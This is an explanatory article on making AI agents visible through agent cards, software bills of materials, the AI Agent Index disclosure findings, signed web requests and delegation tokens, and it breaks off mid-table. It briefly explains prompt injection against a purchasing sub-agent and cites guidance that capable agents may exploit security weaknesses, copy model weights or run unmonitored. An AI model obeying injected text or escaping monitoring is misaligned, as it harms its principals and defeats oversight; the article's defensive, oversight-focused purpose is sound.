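# Making AI agents visible: documentation, identifiers, registries and event logs

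## AI agents, their supply chain and what visibility means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human direction. A person might ask one to book a holiday, repair a program or restock a storeroom. The agent works out the steps and carries them out, which can include searching, filling in forms, sending messages and spending money. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of model that powers chatbots. Several companies usually stand between the person who gives the instruction and the website that takes the payment, and each sees only its own part of the process. Researchers use the word "visibility" for the information that would fill these gaps. Since about 2023, researchers, standards bodies and governments have proposed many ways to get it, including published test results, identifiers, registries and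 stored records of what an agent does.

### What counts as an agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more it acts directly in the world to achieve long-term goals, with little human intervention or specification of how to do so. An image classifier has very little agency, while a language model with a browser and a mailbox has much more. On the paper's account, the model alone is not yet an agent. It becomes one through scaffolding, the software around it that provides tools, memory and a loop for acting. In AutoGPT, an early scaffolding program, the user typed in a high-level goal, and the program had the model repeatedly write out some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action.

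*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots and ordinary software. An agent interacts with the outside world, for example with a flight-booking site, whereas a chatbot interacts only with its user. It can also adapt to vague instructions, while ordinary software needs exact ones. The paper calls each running copy of an agent an agent instance. The same model and scaffolding may work for thousands of customers at once through separate instances, each with its own history, tools and memory. Because instances of one product can serve different people and behave differently, a description of the product omits much of what a stranger dealing with one instance would want to know.

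The current official American definition has the same parts. It comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from NIST, the US standards institute, and two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA. It describes a system with at least one generative model and scaffolding that gives the model tools. Larger systems also have several sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task, and software to coordinate them.

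In US federal documents, "super intelligence", the term in that title, now means AI of any kind, although AI safety writing usually uses "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability. President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Documents from before the order keep their wording. The new term keeps the old statutory definition for now, but the order asks for a proposed new definition within 60 days, so the meaning may change. NIST, the standards institute, has begun to change its communications, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. One of its projects is now titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*,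 where "SI agent" means an AI agent.

### One order for hinges

Suppose a joinery firm with twelve staff needs cabinet hinges. The firm has set up a purchasing agent on an agent-building platform, a web service where customers choose a model, write instructions and connect tools. The model comes from another company. The owner types, "Buy 400 soft-close hinges for under £900, delivered by the 20th."

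The platform sends this to the model together with its standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a request to use one of them, a supplier-search tool that a third company runs, and the platform passes the request on. The tool returns nine listings. The agent starts a sub-agent, which reads the nine suppliers' delivery and returns terms and sends back a short summary. The agent then opens the website of the cheapest supplier, fills in the firm's address and pays £860 with a stored card. This takes four minutes. On the 20th, a box arrives with 400 hinges of the wrong size, and the supplier does not accept returns.

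The joinery firm is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts, and here it is also the user who gives the instructions. The model company and the platform are both developers, a term that covers whoever builds any part of the agent, including its scaffolding. The platform is also the deployer, since it runs the agent and offers it to users. Service providers run the search tool and the supplier's website, and whoever supplies the hardware is the compute provider. One company can hold several of these roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) notes that OpenAI develops and hosts the model for ChatGPT and provides the application, while Mistral developed its Mistral Large model and Microsoft hosted it.

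| Party | Role | What it can see | What it cannot see unless another party passes it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joinery firm | Principal and user | Its own instruction, the agent's final message, the card payment, and as many of the steps between as the platform displays | What the search tool and the website recorded; unpublished test results for the model |
| Model company | Developer and host of the model | Text that goes into and comes out of its model, if it chooses to scan or keep it | Which of the platform's customers is behind the request; what arrived in the box |
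| Platform | Deployer, and developer of the scaffolding | The agent's inputs and outputs, its tool calls, and any sub-agent that the platform itself runs | How the model company trained the model; how the search tool ranked its listings; the inner steps of a sub-agent that runs elsewhere |
| Compute provider | Supplier of hardware | Which account rents the machines, how much and when | In ordinary operation, what the work is for |
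| Search tool | Service provider | One query, the account it came from, the answer | The price limit, the later order, the owner's purpose |
| Supplier's website | Service provider | Pages opened, delivery address, payment | That an agent placed the order, which agent, and what the owner had allowed it to do |

The platform has the widest view, as deployers generally do. Chan and colleagues point out that a deployer can in principle see everything that goes into and out of an agent, though it may choose not to keep the inputs, to respect its users' privacy. A service provider learns only what concerns its own service. The model company's view varies the most. Stein and colleagues observe that a model's host processes the usage data, but that the businesses and people who use the model often expect the host not to look at it. If the platform had downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained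 parameters anyone can copy, and run it on rented machines, the company that made the model would see nothing.

The agent may have bought the wrong hinges because the listing gave a false size, because the sub-agent dropped a measurement from its summary, or because the owner never stated the size. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published in 2023 by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the same difficulty. In its example, a user asks an assistant to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have made the system more reliable, the deployer could have required approval before any purchase, the user could have kept the assistant from making purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent, so each can blame the others. The paper proposes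 that at least one person or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, judged against practices that all sides have agreed on in advance. Its seven candidate practices include the legibility of agent activity, automatic monitoring and attributability, which makes it a close precursor of the later work on visibility.

The word principal comes from law and economics. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, starts from a problem those fields knew long before computers, that whoever delegates a task tends to know less about how it is going than whoever does it. Employers and shareholders deal with this through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that these will work as well on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no employee could match, and he argues for new technical and legal infrastructure with visibility as one of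 its principles. AI agents also differ from employees in legal status. The joinery firm could question, dismiss or sue a human buyer, but an AI agent is not a legal entity, so any claim has to be made against a person or company behind it, which someone must be able to identify.

Practitioners were still asking for this in 2026. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, their demands included visibility into deployed systems, clear responsibilities across vendors, and access to useful evidence.

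### Visibility and three ways to get it

Chan and colleagues define visibility as "information about where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". They prefer the word to "transparency" because they believe regulators use it somewhat more. They distinguish both from explainability, which concerns whether anyone can understand why a system generated a particular output. Visibility would let the supplier know that an agent placed the hinge order for the joinery firm through a certain platform. Even a perfect record of the order might not explain why the model chose one listing over eight others, which is a question of explainability.

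The paper is concerned with agents in use, including those a bank or a cloud company builds for itself and never sells. Tests before release cannot cover everything that happens afterwards, because users and deployers train the model further, connect it to new tools or add scaffolding that makes it better at pursuing goals. The hinge platform did the last two. The paper assesses three kinds of measure for agents in use.

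An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output or request that shows that an agent is acting, and sometimes which one. On an image, it might be a watermark. On a request to a website, it might be a line in the header, the technical information sent with every web request. The designer must decide which outputs carry the identifier (every search, or only the purchase), who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. An identifier can also have an agent card attached, which is a longer record describing the agent, its tests and the parties responsible for it.

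Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can flag it or stop it. Software will do most of the checking, because agents act too fast and are too numerous for people to keep up. Monitoring doesn't require storing any data. The paper compares it to a messaging service, where a filter can delete a harmful message immediately whether or not the company keeps chat logs. A monitor catches only what it can recognise at that moment, such as a breach of a clear rule, a leak of sensitive data or an odd pattern. If the hinge platform held every payment above £1,000 until the owner approved it, that would stop a runaway purchase above the limit but not an £860 order for 400 wrong hinges.

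Activity logs, or event logs, are stored records of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and changes of state. Investigators use them mainly to trace harm back to its cause and to someone's decision. Deployers and service providers can both keep logs. If an agent uses a search engine, the deployer's log would show how the search results changed the agent's behaviour, while the search company's log would show how agents in general affect its service.

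The paper presents these measures as options that vary in how intrusive they are, and which societies should understand better before requiring them. It also acknowledges that people harmed by an agent may see clearly what happened and still lack the power to do anything about it.

### The risks behind the proposals

Chan and colleagues base their case for visibility on five risks. All five stem from removing the human from the loop. An agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices, and its user's lack of skill no longer limits what it can do.

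Malicious use is the most familiar risk. A person without training could have an agent carry out an entire complex, harmful task, whereas earlier AI tools needed an expert to guide them. Holding that person responsible requires a way to trace the agent's actions back to them.

Overreliance on agents can cause harm even when nobody intends it. People may turn to agents for legal or financial business because a human lawyer has become slow and expensive by comparison, and then fail to notice a malfunction they lack the expertise to see. Once other processes depend on the agent, stopping it may also cause damage. To understand this risk, a society needs aggregate data on how much it relies on agents, and for what, more than it needs investigations of particular incidents.

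Delayed and diffuse effects are harder to detect. The paper's example is an agent whose standing goal is to find and hire the people who will contribute most to a company over the long term. It reads applications, interviews candidates, decides whom to hire and later analyses how the recruits perform. A bias in such a system could persist for years and might become apparent only to someone who compared many companies, so records need to remain available after the agent is no longer in use.

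Multi-agent effects arise when agents interact. Automated trading programs reacted to one another's behaviour in the "flash crash" of 2010, and agents built on the same model may share weaknesses and fail together. No single agent's log would reveal this. If a thousand purchasing agents on one model all picked the hinge supplier with the misleading listing, each log would show an ordinary purchase.

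Sub-agents add points of failure because each one can malfunction, be attacked or depart from what the user wanted. Stopping an agent may also mean stopping every sub-agent it has started. "Visibility into AI Agents" (2024) identified no way to tell when an agent had created a sub-agent.

Much of this was still a forecast when the paper appeared, and the paper acknowledged that agents sometimes struggled with even simple tasks. NIST, NSA and CISA now treat the multi-agent and sub-agent risks as things to engineer against. Their advice to organisations that train or test highly capable agents is to expect the agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently, to limit communication between agents to the intended channels, and to watch for ways in which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored.

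### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The hinge platform could add a line to its request stating which agent is calling and for whom, but anyone else could write the same line. Most serious proposals therefore rely on a few cryptographic tools.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, which can be anything from one word to a year of records. Its length is fixed, at 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the platform sends the joinery firm the hash of Monday's log on Monday, the firm can check in June whether the log it receives is the same as the one that existed that Monday. Such a log is called tamper-evident, which means that changes to it can be detected, though not prevented.

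A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key. The platform generates a matching pair of keys, which are in effect very large numbers. It keeps the private key and shares the public one. It signs the hinge order by running a calculation on the order's hash and the private key. The website then checks the signature with the public key. The check succeeds only if the signature was made with that private key and the order has not changed since.

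The website still has to verify whose public key it holds. A certificate is a statement that a certain key belongs to a certain name, signed by a party that others already trust. Web browsers rely on certificates, issued by organisations called certificate authorities, whenever they open a secure (HTTPS) connection. Chan and colleagues suggest that agent identifiers may need similar bodies, and point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority whose free and automatic certificates did much to spread HTTPS.

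Verifying who made a statement doesn't show that the statement is true. A web certificate shows that the browser has reached the domain in the address bar, but the shop at that domain may still be a fraud. An attestation, a signed statement that some fact about a system holds, has the same limit. If the platform signs a claim that its purchasing agent never exceeds a budget, the website can be sure that the platform made the claim, but the signature doesn't make it any more certain that the agent stays within the budget.

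### Where the views part

Some advocates would start with documentation, in which developers and deployers publish what each agent can do and how they tested it. Others would start with signed identifiers, so that the supplier's website could verify what it is dealing with. A public register could go further and name a responsible person for every agent, though some prefer linked registries run by many organisations, or catalogues that companies keep of their own agents. Advocates of full event logging argue that what an agent did is better evidence than what anyone promised about it. Critics of all these proposals fear that records of agents will amount to records of people, and that a few large companies will hold them.

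These camps disagree less about principle than about three matters of fact. The first is whether outsiders can believe a declared capability or safety property when the party declaring it usually has something to sell. The second is whether logs reveal harm in time to prevent it or only explain it afterwards. The third is whether visibility measures can reach operators who do not cooperate. The joinery firm uses a commercial platform that could sign, register and record whatever a law required. When someone runs a downloaded model on private hardware, there is no separate deployer to do any of this, which gives a person planning harm good reason to choose that route.

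## The case for publishing what each agent can do and how it was tested

Developers of large language models often publish a system card, which describes a model, the tests they ran on it and the results. Advocates of documentation want a similar record for each agent, because the tools, memory and permissions a builder adds can change what the model is able to do.

In a chat window, the model behind the hinge order could at worst have recommended the wrong hinges. Once the platform connected it to a search tool and a stored payment card, it could also buy them. If the agent saved the wrong hinge size to memory after the first order, every later order would start from that size. Permissions determine how much a mistake can cost, so the same model with the same tools is a smaller risk with a £100 spending limit than with a £10,000 one. The model company's system card covers none of this, because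 the company doesn't know what the platform and the joinery firm have added.

Several groups would use a record of the whole agent. The joinery firm's owner, choosing between two platforms, would check whether either had tested its purchasing agents on misleading listings. A regulator with complaints about one platform would look up which others used the same parts. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) also mentions auditors, who could use such records to decide what to examine, and developers, who could compare their product with others.

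### What an agent card would contain

Chan and colleagues base their agent card on earlier documents for datasets and models. The card could describe the underlying system, the specific instance, and the people and companies involved.

The underlying system is roughly the product that the platform offers to all its customers. This part of the card would give test results for how independently the system can act and how wide a range of tasks it can do. It would also list red flags, such as earlier incidents or worrying results in tests for dangerous capabilities, and dependencies, such as the model the product is built on. The platform could write this part once and revise it whenever the product changed.

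For the joinery firm's own instance, the card would record whether a user or another agent started it, which tools it can reach, what permissions it has, whether it has a set lifetime and which sector it works in. It would also include estimates of how many people the agent can directly affect, how badly, and how easily a human can oversee it. Chan and colleagues include both the goal the user specified and the goal the system appears to be achieving. The platform can copy the first from the owner's message, but someone has to watch the agent to fill in the second. They might notice, for instance, that it always picks the lowest price and gives little weight to size.

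The last part names the user, the compute provider, the developers, the tool providers, and any people the agent has interacted with. In the paper's example, a regulator receives reports of an agent running financial scams. The regulator takes the identifier from the transactions, finds the matching card, and asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. A service provider could use the card earlier, to refuse requests from agents that do not meet its security standards.

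Much of such a card could not be public. If the hinge supplier could read the agent's goal, it would learn that the joinery firm would pay up to £900, and would have little reason to offer the hinges for £860. A workable scheme would probably publish the part about the product and share the rest only with parties that have a reason to see it. Chan and colleagues add that a fuller card intrudes more on users and takes more money and expertise to compile and analyse, so they would match its length to the risk of the activity. An agent that buys hinges might then need half a page, and one that trades shares much more.

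### A bill of materials for the purchasing agent

Ordinary software already has a standard way to record dependencies. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, the supplier and version of each, and how they depend on one another. It is most useful in an emergency, such as in December 2021, when a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that programs use to write logs, became public. Many organisations did not know whether they had Log4j, because it was often deep inside products they had bought. With a bill of materials for each product, they could have searched for it by name.

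Two formats are in wide use. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. Both are machine-readable and now cover AI. CycloneDX added a component type for machine-learning models in 2023, whose entries can include a model card. SPDX added profiles for AI systems and datasets in 2024, with fields for a model's limitations, performance measures and degree of autonomy.

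US government guidance on these lists began with conventional software. In 2021 the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, set out seven minimum fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other identifiers, its dependencies, the list's author and the time the list was written. A draft revision that CISA published in 2025 adds a cryptographic hash of each component, among other things.

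A short bill of materials for the joinery firm's agent might look like this. The platform is the author, the date is 2 October 2026, and the version numbers are invented.

| Component | Supplier | Version | How a reader could check it | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent, as the joinery firm set it up | Platform | Configuration 14 | Hash of the settings file | Everything below |
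| Language model | Model company | Release of 11 June 2026 | Name and date only | Nothing listed |
| Scaffolding | Platform | 4.2.1 | Hash of the code | Language model |
| Standing instructions | Platform | Revision 37 | Hash of the text | Nothing listed |
| Sub-agent that reads suppliers' terms | Platform | Revision 9 | Hash of its instructions | Language model, scaffolding |
| Supplier-search tool | Search company | Interface version 2 | Web address only | Nothing listed |
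| Card-payment connector | Payment company | 3.0.5 | Hash of the code | Scaffolding |

If a researcher found that version 3.0.5 of the payment connector leaked card numbers, the platform could identify every affected customer within minutes. The entries for the model and the search tool are less reliable because both run on other companies' machines, so the platform has no file to hash and can only repeat the version that the supplier gives. The search company could change how it ranks hinges without changing the version of its interface, and the list would not show the change.

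Even a perfect list would not have prevented the wrong order. It identifies the sub-agent and its instructions, but it doesn't include the spending limit or any test of how often the sub-agent leaves a measurement out of its summary. A bill of materials can supply the dependencies section of an agent card, but the tests and permissions have to come from elsewhere.

### How 30 agents measured up

The best evidence on how much developers already publish is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which records public information about 30 agents as of 31 December 2025.

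To qualify, a product had to meet four conditions for agency. It had to do most of a task on its own, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change its surroundings with tools it chose itself, and handle vague instructions and new tasks. It also needed some sign of importance, which could be at least 10,000 online searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub for an open-source project, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several industry and safety initiatives. Finally, the product had to be public, usable without engineering skills and suited to general tasks, which ruled out internal company agents and those built only for coding or legal work.

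This narrowed 95 candidates to 12 chat applications with tools, five agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 enterprise platforms where businesses set up their own agents. The hinge platform would belong to the last group.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 across all agents. The fields covered the product, the company, the technical design, the user's control over the agent, its interactions with other systems, and safety. Seven of the authors divided the work by field, so that the same person assessed a given field for every agent. At least one other author reviewed each entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They then had a language model with web search look for errors, and checked its suggestions by hand.

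The researchers used only public sources, such as product documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers. They opened accounts to look at some of the products but ran no tests on them. The Index therefore measures disclosure, and a product with many blank fields may be safer than one with every field filled in. The researchers wrote "None found" where they could find no information and "None" where they had confirmed that a feature was absent. They did not count a test of the underlying model alone as a test of the agent unless the developer had put the test properly in context.

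They found no public information for 227 of the Index's 1,350 fields. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) were blank, compared with about 8% of the other fields. The 8% figure makes developers look slightly more open than they are, because those other fields include basics like the product's name and website. Enterprise platforms had the highest share of blank safety fields, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat applications at 44%.

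The largest gaps were in safety testing, where a buyer would most want evidence. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, but their developers often disclosed no safety evaluation. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, developers had disclosed safety tests of the agent for only four of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy.

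The same four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent and Codex from OpenAI, Claude Code from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use from Google. The count depends on what qualifies as an agent's card, and in a case study of ChatGPT Agent, Staufer and colleagues count only two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, but it relied heavily on evidence about its underlying model, Opus 4.5. Its entries for internal safety results and third-party testing both refer to that model's system card. A filled field could also contain very little information, since the average entry was 14 words long.

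Nearly all the agents ran on models from the GPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) or Gemini (Google) families. The main exceptions were agents from Chinese developers with their own models. Staufer and colleagues point out that a fault, an outage or a price rise in one family could affect many products at once. They also see an advantage, because evaluators can concentrate on a few models. This helps only so far, because understanding an agent takes more than understanding its model.

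### Comparison with the first Index

Casper and colleagues had compiled the first edition a year earlier, with looser criteria that let in academic projects and specialised agents.

| | First Index | 2025 Index |
|---|---|---|
| Situation as of | 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| Agents | 67 | 30 |
| Fields per agent | 33 | 45 |
| No public results from internal safety tests | 62 (93%) | 25 (83%) |
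| No public information on external safety tests | 61 (91%) | 23 (77%) |
| Developers who responded | 36% | 23% |

Casper and colleagues also found that developers disclose more about features than about safety. Of the 67 systems, 47 had public documentation and 33 had public code, but only 13 had a published safety policy.

The smaller share of blanks in the second edition may come entirely from the choice of agents rather than from progress. The new criteria favoured large, well-funded companies, and in both editions a few large companies did most of the safety reporting. The researchers also rewrote most of their questions, leaving only nine fields unchanged.

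In August 2026 the AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition as the current one. The index accepts corrections through an online form. The 2025 edition doesn't cover anything developers first published in 2026, and because these products change so fast, some entries are bound to be out of date.

### Where safety information gets lost

All four agents with system cards came from companies that also make the underlying model. OpenAI, for example, controls both the model and the scaffolding of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it, so it can test the whole product. The hinge agent, by contrast, passed through a model company, a platform and a joinery firm, and some safety information is lost at each handover.

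Suppose the model company tests for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides text in a web page or file so that a model will mistake it for an instruction. The company has its model read a page containing such text, and the model ignores the text 98 times out of 100. The platform's sub-agent reads nine suppliers' pages for every order. If all nine contained hidden instructions and each had an independent 2% chance of success, the sub-agent would resist all nine only about 83% of the time (0.98 to the ninth power), and roughly one order in six would go wrong. Real pages are rarely hostile, and the attempts would not be independent, because wording that works once tends to work again. The model's 98% is therefore a poor guide to the agent's true failure rate, which the platform could learn only by testing the agent.

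The platform might run such tests and keep the results private, or it might run none and refer customers to the model's system card. When the joinery firm signs up, it may see only a security certificate and a list of optional protections. Of the 13 enterprise platforms in the 2025 Index, seven described protections that customers could set up but did not describe any sandboxing, which means running an agent in a closed-off environment. The AI Agent Index's *Glean Agents* entry is typical. It lists a filter against prompt injection that customers of Glean, a workplace software company, can add. Readers cannot tell from a published description of the filter whether a particular customer has turned it on.

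The model company also lacks information from the platform and the joinery firm. It cannot design a realistic test for a purchasing agent without knowing which tools the platform has connected or how much the joinery firm lets the agent spend. Staufer and colleagues conclude that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure regulators and buyers who rely on them.

Their case study of Breeze Agents, from the business software company HubSpot, shows how this works in a real product. A business creates an agent by filling in templates, and HubSpot's system automatically selects one of OpenAI's models. By default the agent needs a user's approval to act, but a business can also set it to start whenever certain data changes and run in the background without approval. The agent works mainly on the business's own databases and tools, which limits the damage it could do elsewhere.

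HubSpot discloses that it uses a protective layer called PurpleLlama and that a security firm, PacketLabs, carried out a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in). Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for that test. HubSpot's own *Breeze Agents* page lists three frameworks under "Security Controls": NIST's framework for managing AI risks and two OWASP lists for applications built on language models. These are useful guides for developers, but a buyer cannot tell from their names what HubSpot tested or found.

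HubSpot and the customer each contribute part of a finished Breeze agent. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use a customer will make of its templates, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. If such an agent sent a hundred clients the wrong renewal date, HubSpot would know the template and the customer would know the instructions and the data, but neither could have fully assessed the combination in advance from what it knew. Staufer and colleagues say that such gaps can also lead to sturdier solutions. That seems most likely where each side builds protections that do not depend on trusting the other.

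### Silence, cost and selective disclosure

Companies can reasonably object that a blank field doesn't mean they failed to test. Both teams of researchers acknowledge that developers may have internal safety practices they don't make public, and a large customer may receive test results under a confidentiality agreement. The Index therefore supports only the claim that outsiders could not find results for 25 of the 30 agents, not that those agents went untested. That is enough to argue for publication, because the hinge supplier, an independent researcher and a twelve-person joinery firm have little chance of obtaining confidential reports. General secrecy doesn't fully explain the blanks, since several of the same developers published capability scores. Staufer and colleagues regard this as a mild form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level principles but are selective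 with the evidence needed to judge the risk.

The low response rate is a weakness in the data. The researchers wrote to the companies on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January, a period that included Christmas and New Year. Only 23% responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. Some errors probably remain, especially where a company publishes in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two that the team covered. Even so, a company with published test results could have corrected a blank entry by sending a link. The other companies' failure to respond is weak evidence of anything, but it doesn't undermine the main finding.

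Cost is a more serious objection. A platform with 10,000 customers may host 10,000 different agents, and it cannot run a full set of safety tests on each. It could test a few of the riskiest configurations and publish the settings the results apply to. Staufer and colleagues took a similar shortcut when they assessed each platform by the most capable agent a customer could easily set up. The work would still be harder for a small developer to afford than for Google, which is a good reason to ask for less when an agent can do little damage.

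Publication can also help attackers. A complete list of an agent's tools, versions and defences would save them some research, and Staufer and colleagues worried that even their Index might lead attackers to vulnerable products. They reported only what was already public. Developers could publish their test methods and overall results but withhold the details of a weakness until they had fixed it. Outsiders could already report security flaws through a dedicated programme for 18 of the 30 agents, in some cases for a reward.

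Staufer and colleagues think that voluntary reporting has fallen short and that governments may need to require it in a standard form. Casper and colleagues had already warned that companies would be likely to fill in the fields selectively or with as little as possible, which is partly why they declined to score developers. A legal requirement would strengthen the temptation to do so. "We conduct regular safety testing" would fill a field but would not help the joinery firm. A better rule would require the exact version and settings of the agent tested, the method, the number of attempts and the number of failures. Readers would still have to decide whether to believe the figures, but they could compare the version in the report with the one in the bill of materials to check whether the company had tested the agent it was now selling.

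## The case for signed agent identifiers

Published test results help the hinge supplier only if it can tell which agent is visiting its website. The joinery firm's order looked the same to the supplier as a human shopper's. Advocates of signed identifiers argue that anyone dealing with an agent should be able to check, during the transaction, which agent it is and whom it is acting for.

*IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Chan, Kolt and colleagues, argues for identifiers by describing problems people currently face without them. A user cannot verify that a system holds a safety certificate, an investigator doesn't know whom to investigate after an incident, and nobody knows whom to contact to shut down a system that has gone wrong. The paper compares IDs for AI systems to those for aircraft, which can identify a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. An AI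 system's ID would identify one instance, such as a single chat session, and lead to information about the product behind it.

The timing matters because the supplier has more choices before it takes the money than a week later, when it can only argue about the refund. Before taking payment, it could refuse the order, ask for a human's confirmation or set a lower limit for agents it doesn't recognise.

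*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) points out other reasons services want identification. They may want to give agents a faster way to exchange information than a page designed for people, or to separate legitimate requests from malicious ones. Each purpose calls for different information, and some don't require identifying the agent at all. A scheme's usefulness therefore depends largely on three design choices.

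### Which outputs, visible to whom, and how specific

The platform could attach an identifier to every page the agent opens or only to the purchase. If every page view carried one, the supplier could count agents' visits and slow down any agent that overloaded its site, but it would also learn everything the joinery firm had looked at before buying. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where a system can have a large effect on the world, such as through financial transactions or contact with people. By that test, the £860 payment would carry an identifier and the search for hinges would not. But agents can also do damage without buying anything, for instance when thousands of them read a small shop's pages at once. A scheme could deal with this by putting a vague identifier on every request and a precise one on payments.

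The identifier could be readable by everyone who handles the request, or it could be a random reference number that means something only to the platform. The supplier would check the platform's signature on the number, and the platform would keep the list linking each number to a customer, so it could look up the joinery firm after a complaint. If the number changed with every order, two suppliers could not find out by comparing records that they had the same customer. Flanagan observes that a service can often verify an agent's authority to do something without knowing who granted it.

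An identifier can also be more or less specific. The label "AI agent" is enough for a shop that only wants to send agents to a separate page. The platform's name gives the shop someone to contact, and the product's version lets the shop look up published tests of that version. The shop needs to know the specific instance if it wants to stop one malfunctioning agent without cutting off the platform's other customers. However, people disagree about what counts as one agent.

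Specific identifiers take more upkeep, since an instance may exist for only four minutes. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) argues that conventional identity systems fail here because they were designed for long-lived human accounts. It proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity tied to claims that others can verify, such as a signature over the agent's current code and model. A service would check both again at every critical operation. If someone altered the hinge agent's scaffolding between the search and the payment, the check at the payment would fail. The method has the same gap as the bill of materials, since the platform holds no copy of the model.

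### Signing the hinge order

Web requests can already name the program that sent them in an unsigned header called User-Agent. Websites can also check whether a request's IP address, which shows where on the network it came from, is on a list published by the agent's operator. An address is harder to fake than a name, but it is little help when the agent runs on a customer's laptop or shares rented machines with other programs.

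A website can check an agent's signature wherever the agent runs. In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, published a method for signing web requests as RFC 9421. The method fills a gap in HTTPS, which normally proves the website's identity to the visitor but not the visitor's to the website.

Suppose the purchasing agent is ready to order at 10:00 on 2 October 2026. The platform's software hashes the body of the request, which contains the quantity, the price and the delivery address, and puts the hash in the Content-Digest header. It then writes a short text, called the signature base, containing each part of the request that the signature will protect.

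| Part of the signed text | Value for the hinge order | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Method | POST, which submits data | Someone turning the order into another kind of request |
| Authority | The supplier's domain | Someone sending the order to a different shop |
| Path | /orders | Someone redirecting it to another part of the site |
| Content-Digest | Hash of the body | Someone changing 400 hinges to 4,000 |
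| Created and expires | 10:00:00 and 10:01:00 | Someone submitting the order later |
| Nonce | A random string, for one use | Someone submitting it twice within the minute |
| Key ID | The platform's third key | A mix-up over which public key to use |

The platform signs this text with its private key and adds two more headers to the request. One, Signature-Input, lists the protected fields, the times, the nonce and the key ID, and the other holds the signature. The platform doesn't send the signature base, because the website can rebuild it from the request.

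To check the signature, the website needs the platform's public key, but RFC 9421 doesn't specify how to find it. Under Web Bot Auth, a draft specification for agents and other automated visitors, operators publish their keys at a standard location on their own domain, and each request includes a signed header that points there. The website can fetch the key over HTTPS and keep a copy. The domain's certificate connects the key to the platform's domain name, so a valid signature links the order to the platform.

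The website now rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed the path on the way, the rebuilt text differs from the signed one and the check fails. The website must also hash the body and compare the result with the Content-Digest header. The signature covers this header but not the body itself, so a website that skipped this step would accept an altered quantity under a valid signature.

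An exact copy of the order would still pass. Someone who found one in a badly protected server log could submit it again, and the joinery firm would receive 800 hinges. Engineers call this a replay. To prevent it, the website rejects expired requests, stores each nonce until its request expires, and refuses any second request with the same nonce. The list of nonces stays short because each request is valid for only a minute. RFC 9421 makes the expiry time and the nonce optional, so a website that wants this protection has to require both.

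If every check passes, the supplier knows that someone with access to the platform's private key signed this exact order, for this shop, within the last minute, but not whether the joinery firm's owner wanted hinges. The supplier also can't be sure that software placed the order, since the platform could sign an employee's requests with the same key. A hijacked agent's orders would still carry valid signatures, because the platform's software signs whatever the agent submits. Anyone who stole the key could sign as the platform until the platform withdrew it.

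### Delegation for one purchase

The signature identifies the platform, but the supplier also needs a statement from the principal's side to learn whom the agent is working for and what it may do. South, Marro and colleagues propose a format for this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with" buttons and prompts that ask whether an app may read a calendar. It uses three signed records, called tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, the delegation token, refers to both and states what the user has allowed the agent to do.

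For the hinge order, the owner would log in through the firm's identity provider, the company that manages its staff accounts, and approve the purchase. The provider would then sign a delegation token for the purchasing agent. Tokens with a narrower scope can be derived from that one.

| | Purchasing agent's main token | Sub-agent's token | Token for the chosen supplier |
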